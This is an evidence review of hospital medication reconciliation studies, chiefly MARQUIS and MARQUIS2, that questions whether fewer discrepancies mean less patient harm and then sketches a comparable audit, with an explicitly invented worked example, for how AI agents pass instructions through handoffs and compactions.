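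In *Effect of medication reconciliation interventions on outcomes* (2019), Anderson, Schnipper and colleagues compared eleven reviews. Neither of the two reviews that looked at clinically significant discrepancies found an effect. One of the five that looked at healthcare use found an effect, and none of the four that looked at clinical outcomes did. The reviews cover many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from eleven independent reviews.

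Newer evidence is thin. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Impact of pharmacist-supported transition of care services in the Middle East*, pooled two trials with 801 patients and found that pharmacist support cut the odds of a preventable drug injury by 66%. The range was wide, from 6% to 87%, the two trials differed considerably, and many of the injuries were reported by patients who knew which group they were in. By contrast, AHRQ mentions a 2022 programme that included reconciliation but didn't reduce the share of patients with a drug injury after discharge.

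### How MARQUIS counted errors

The MARQUIS study measured errors more carefully than most studies. Each month, a trained pharmacist at each hospital selected about 22 patients from the previous day's admissions, in an order set by random numbers. The pharmacist spent about 21 minutes compiling each patient's medication history, independently of the ward staff, then used it as the standard for checking the ward's own history, the admission orders and the discharge orders.

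Doctors then rated each unintentional discrepancy for potential harm, without knowing whether the hospital had begun its improvements. The pharmacists who counted the discrepancies knew, which could have influenced their counts. They also warned the ward when they saw a potentially severe error, so some errors never reached the discharge orders. These compromises are reasonable, but they make the results less exact than they look.

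The hospitals chose their improvements from a toolkit of 11, with a visiting doctor as mentor. *Effects of a multifaceted medication reconciliation quality improvement intervention on patient safety* (Schnipper, Mixon and colleagues, 2018) reports the final results for 1,648 patients at five hospitals, a sixth having dropped out. Compared with the earlier trend, discrepancies overall fell by 8% a month. Potentially harmful ones, the study's main measure, fell by 3% a month, but the data are compatible with anything from a 14% monthly fall to an 8% monthly rise.

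Even the 8% depends on the assumption that discrepancies would have kept increasing without the improvements. They had been increasing on the wards that later made improvements, and the improvements reversed that trend. If the increase would have stopped anyway, the 8% is too high.

The result for harmful discrepancies also depended on the analysis. Without adjustment for differences between patients and between hospitals, these discrepancies fell by 11% a month, a change unlikely to be due to chance. That result did not hold when Schnipper and colleagues adjusted for those differences. The 11% fall had been the main result of an earlier analysis for the study's funder.

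### Hospitals that changed record systems

That earlier analysis, by Schnipper, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Multicenter Medication Reconciliation Quality Improvement Study (MARQUIS)*, gives separate figures for the four hospitals that used the toolkit. AHRQ dates the document to 2024, but the project ended in 2014. The figures are averages per patient on the wards that made improvements:

| Hospital | All discrepancies, before and after | Potentially harmful, before and after |
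|---|---|---|
| Site 2 | 2.00, 2.44 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| Site 3 | 4.10, 3.11 | 0.30, 0.18 |
| Site 4, with a new record system | 2.09, 2.56 | 0.19, 0.79 |
| Site 5 | 3.45, 4.10 | 0.35, 0.26 |

At site 4, total discrepancies rose by less than a quarter while potentially harmful ones quadrupled. At sites 2 and 5, the total rose while potentially harmful discrepancies fell. These averages aren't adjusted for differences between patients, and some of the changes may be due to chance. Still, they suggest that the total is a poor measure of potential harm.

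Site 4 had the lowest rate of harmful discrepancies until it installed a new electronic record system. Site 1 also installed one, from a different supplier, and made none of the toolkit's improvements. Its harmful discrepancies rose from 0.46 to 0.98 per patient. Neither hospital had a proper comparison group, so the systems may not be the only cause.

Mixon, Kripalani and colleagues (2019), in *An On-Treatment Analysis of the MARQUIS Study*, suggest that installing a record system takes attention away from medication safety. They also blame the design of the systems' reconciliation screens and staff who skip steps. Their analysis compares what happened to potentially harmful discrepancies after each kind of change:

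| Change at the hospital | Potentially harmful discrepancies (95% range) |
|---|---|
| Hired staff for discharge reconciliation and counselling | 52% lower (23% to 69% lower) |
| Defined who was responsible for what | 47% lower (13% to 68% lower) |
| Trained existing staff for discharge reconciliation and counselling | 36% lower (11% to 54% lower) |
| Hired staff to take histories | 2% lower (42% lower to 65% higher) |
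| Trained existing staff to take histories | 38% higher (21% to 57% higher) |
| Installed a new record system | 121% higher (64% to 197% higher) |

The result for training was surprising. Mixon and colleagues suspect that hospitals trained busy nurses without giving them time for the task or checking that they could do it. Once many people were trained, each may have left the job to someone else. Some hospitals may also have used training as a reason to delay hiring.

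These percentages are uncertain, so the order of the rows is probably more useful than the exact figures. For example, only one hospital defined responsibilities this way, and in the earlier analysis, hiring discharge staff was associated with a fall of about 85%, not 52%.

### What MARQUIS2 added

*Effects of a refined evidence-based toolkit and mentored implementation on medication reconciliation* (Schnipper, Reyes Nieva and colleagues, 2021) reports much better results from the second study, which sampled 4,947 patients at 18 North American hospitals. Discrepancies fell from 2.85 to 0.98 per patient during the project. At the 17 hospitals with enough data, the rate fell 5% a month faster than the earlier trend.

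Schnipper, Reyes Nieva and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a Medication Reconciliation Toolkit to Improve Patient Safety (MARQUIS2)*, looked separately at two kinds of measures. The hospitals could choose from 17 organisation-wide measures, such as new staff roles or better software. They could also take measures for individual patients, such as having a trained person take the medication history in the emergency department.

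The organisation-wide measures did little by themselves. Among patients who received no individual help, discrepancies averaged 2.40 in the first six months, when hospitals had adopted few such measures, and 2.25 in the last six, when they had adopted about eight each. But in those last six months, patients who received individual help had about a third as many discrepancies as those who didn't. The share of patients who received this help rose from about 20% to 60%, which probably explains much of the overall improvement.

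These patients were not selected at random, so staff may have reached the easier cases first, although the analysis adjusted for age, type of ward, and how well patients understood their medicines.

A later analysis, *What works in medication reconciliation* (Schnipper, Reyes Nieva and colleagues, 2023), found 60% fewer discrepancies when a trained clinician took the patient's medication history in the emergency department. Discrepancies were 43% lower with admission reconciliation by a trained clinician and 36% lower with discharge reconciliation. Training staff to take histories was now associated with fewer errors, possibly because MARQUIS2 had added practice cases and a competence test.

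MARQUIS2 didn't rate the severity of discrepancies. Mixon, Smith and colleagues (2019) write in *Design of MARQUIS2* that dropping the ratings and some patient data let the team study 18 hospitals for the cost of five. They argue that harmful and total discrepancies had improved together in earlier work, but this is a weak basis because the total fell in MARQUIS without a clear fall in harmful ones. MARQUIS2 is good evidence that hospitals can make orders more accurate, but it doesn't show how much they reduced the danger to patients.

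### Why harm may not fall with discrepancies

Since most discrepancies are not dangerous, a hospital could reduce its count of them considerably without preventing much harm. In a trial of 85 patients that Mueller and colleagues reviewed, though, serious errors seem to have fallen roughly in line with the rest. At discharge, 68% of patients under usual care had a discrepancy, compared with 39% of those with a pharmacist, and reviewers saw potential for serious harm in about 30% of the discrepancies in both groups.

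Estimates of injury also differ. *Effectiveness of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on medication errors at hospital discharge* cites a study in which a fifth of unintentional admission discrepancies led to a drug injury, even during a short stay. AHRQ says discrepancies after discharge appear to have little clinical effect. Both could be right, since errors at admission and errors after discharge affect patients differently.

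Staff can also complete a form without doing the work it records. Schnipper and colleagues mention two large hospitals where patients averaged more than one potentially harmful discrepancy each, although staff had documented reconciliation as complete. Managers probably influence this through what they reward. At the MARQUIS2 hospitals that Stolldorf and colleagues studied, some teams checked the accuracy of drug lists or watched staff reconcile them, while others praised wards for completing reconciliation for every patient. Measuring completion takes less work, but a ward can reach 100% even if its lists are inaccurate.

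Defenders of reconciliation can reply that trials are too small to detect the harm it prevents, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose 10% of patients return to hospital within a month, medication-list errors cause one in ten of these returns, and reconciliation prevents half of those. The return rate would fall from 10% to 9.5%. A trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, but Cochrane's estimate for readmissions comes from 1,206 patients in total.

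In a typical recent study, *Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China*, 65.7% of patients who received reconciliation had a discrepancy at discharge, compared with 79.8% of those who did not. Readmission rates were 9.6% and 10.4%, but each group had fewer than 400 patients, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

A benefit should be easier to detect in outcomes closer to the original error, and sometimes it is. One study in Mueller and colleagues' review found 43% fewer injuries from prescribing errors at admission, but no difference in injuries from all prescribing changes at admission. The pharmacist-led programmes also saw a larger fall in visits for drug injuries than in readmissions of all kinds. These results are consistent with a real benefit that is diluted in broader measures.

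Small samples don't explain every disappointing result. Mueller and colleagues also include a study of 34,088 patients in which readmissions rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11%, after a hospital introduced an electronic reconciliation tool at discharge. Other changes over the same period may have caused the rise. But the trial of 3,491 patients described earlier had a comparison group, and it found fewer discrepancies but no fewer drug injuries. Good reconciliation probably prevents some harm, but less than the fall in discrepancies suggests.

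### An audit for agents

No published study appears to have audited an agent's handoffs in the way MARQUIS audited drug orders. Salle and colleagues came closest with their check of real coding sessions, but they counted only losses. Task success is a poor substitute, because an agent can finish its task with an outdated rule in its context, or act acceptably after a damaged handoff. An audit modelled on MARQUIS would work like this:

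1. Choose handoffs at random, including compactions, briefs for subagents and the messages subagents return.
2. Have someone list the instructions in force at that moment, and those that had ended, before reading the handoff. The list should come from transcripts, version histories and the people who gave the instructions.
3. Compare the list with the text the receiving agent got. Ask whether each difference was intentional, since a brief can properly leave out rules that don't affect the job.
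4. Count omission and commission errors separately. A rule that arrives as mere advice is an omission, because its binding force is missing.
5. Record whether the sender had the wrong list or had the right list and passed it on wrongly.
6. Have two people rate the severity of each error without knowing whether it came before or after the change under test.
7. Give copies of the receiving agent requests on which the instruction matters, in a test project where they can do no damage.

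The second step takes the most work, and the auditor can't shorten it by starting from the agent's own summary. A second auditor should redo some of the lists to check how closely the two agree. The auditor should also ask people whether they still want each old rule, because the documents may not show this.

Counting each type of error separately matters because a total can hide what changed. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration*, a 2025 review, describes a project at a small rural hospital that counted wrongly added and omitted drugs in 200 older heart patients. Wrongly added drugs fell from 1.80 to 0.20 per patient, and omitted drugs fell from 1.76 to 0.01. But the share of patients with any discrepancy fell only from 94% to 81%, because that figure included changes doctors had made on purpose.

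An audit's rates are useful mainly for comparison with earlier rates from the same audit. *The impact of medication reconciliation and review on clinical outcomes* (2014) covers studies in which the share of patients with an unintentional discrepancy ranged from 3.4% to 98.2%. Much of that range must come from differences in definitions and methods. If two companies each reported an "instruction error rate" for their agents, the rates would probably be hard to compare for the same reason.

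The auditor should also note the model, the software version, and whether the check under test ran on that handoff. A new model could change the error rate as much as a new record system seems to have done at site 4. And as in MARQUIS2, an installed safeguard may do nothing for the handoffs it doesn't reach.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a team audits 50 handoffs, then changes its software to save every rule and restore it after compaction. The software has no way to retire a rule. The team then audits another 50 handoffs. Each handoff involves eight instructions, six in force and two that have ended, so each audit covers 300 instructions that should get through and 100 that shouldn't.

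The team also runs two tests for each handoff on a copy of the receiving agent. One checks whether the agent obeys a current rule, and the other checks whether it still follows a rule that has ended.

| Invented result | Before | After | Change (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors, out of 300 | 60 (20%) | 12 (4%) | 16 points lower (9 to 23 lower) |
| Commission errors, out of 100 | 10 (10%) | 25 (25%) | 15 points higher (4 to 26 higher) |
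| All errors per handoff | 1.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 lower (0.18 to 1.14 lower) |
| Serious errors per handoff | 0.16 | 0.16 | None (0.16 lower to 0.16 higher) |
| Agent broke a rule in force, out of 50 | 9 (18%) | 2 (4%) | 14 points lower (2 to 26 lower) |
| Agent followed an ended rule, out of 50 | 4 (8%) | 11 (22%) | 14 points higher (0 to 28 higher) |

There were eight serious errors in each audit. Before the change, six of them were lost safeguards such as "ask before deleting". Afterwards, seven were old permissions that the software kept restoring. If the team reported only the third row, it would announce that errors had fallen by almost half, without showing that one kind of serious error had largely replaced the other.

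For the omission errors, the range extends on each side of the 16-point difference by

1.96 × √(*D* × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, 0.20 and 0.04, and *n* is the 300 instructions in each audit. *D* adjusts for errors that occur together, since one poor summary can lose several rules at once. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of instructions per handoff and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same handoff. With *m* = 6 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.2, *D* is 2 and the formula gives about 7 points. Omitting *D* would give about 5 and overstate the certainty of the result.

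If handoffs carry different numbers of instructions, the team should compare errors per instruction as well as per handoff. Mixon and colleagues planned a similar adjustment for the number of drugs each patient took, because a longer list gives more chances for error.

The row for serious errors provides little evidence of any change. With eight in each audit, the true rate could have more than doubled or fallen by 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving, the team would need about 300 handoffs in each audit. If each independent list took 20 minutes to compile, about as long as a patient's history took in MARQUIS, each audit would take 100 hours.

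A team that saves the agent's state before each handoff can run the same 300 handoffs through both the old and new software, using the same model, and check both results against one set of lists. This halves the work of making lists and rules out a new model or an unusually hard month as the cause of any difference.
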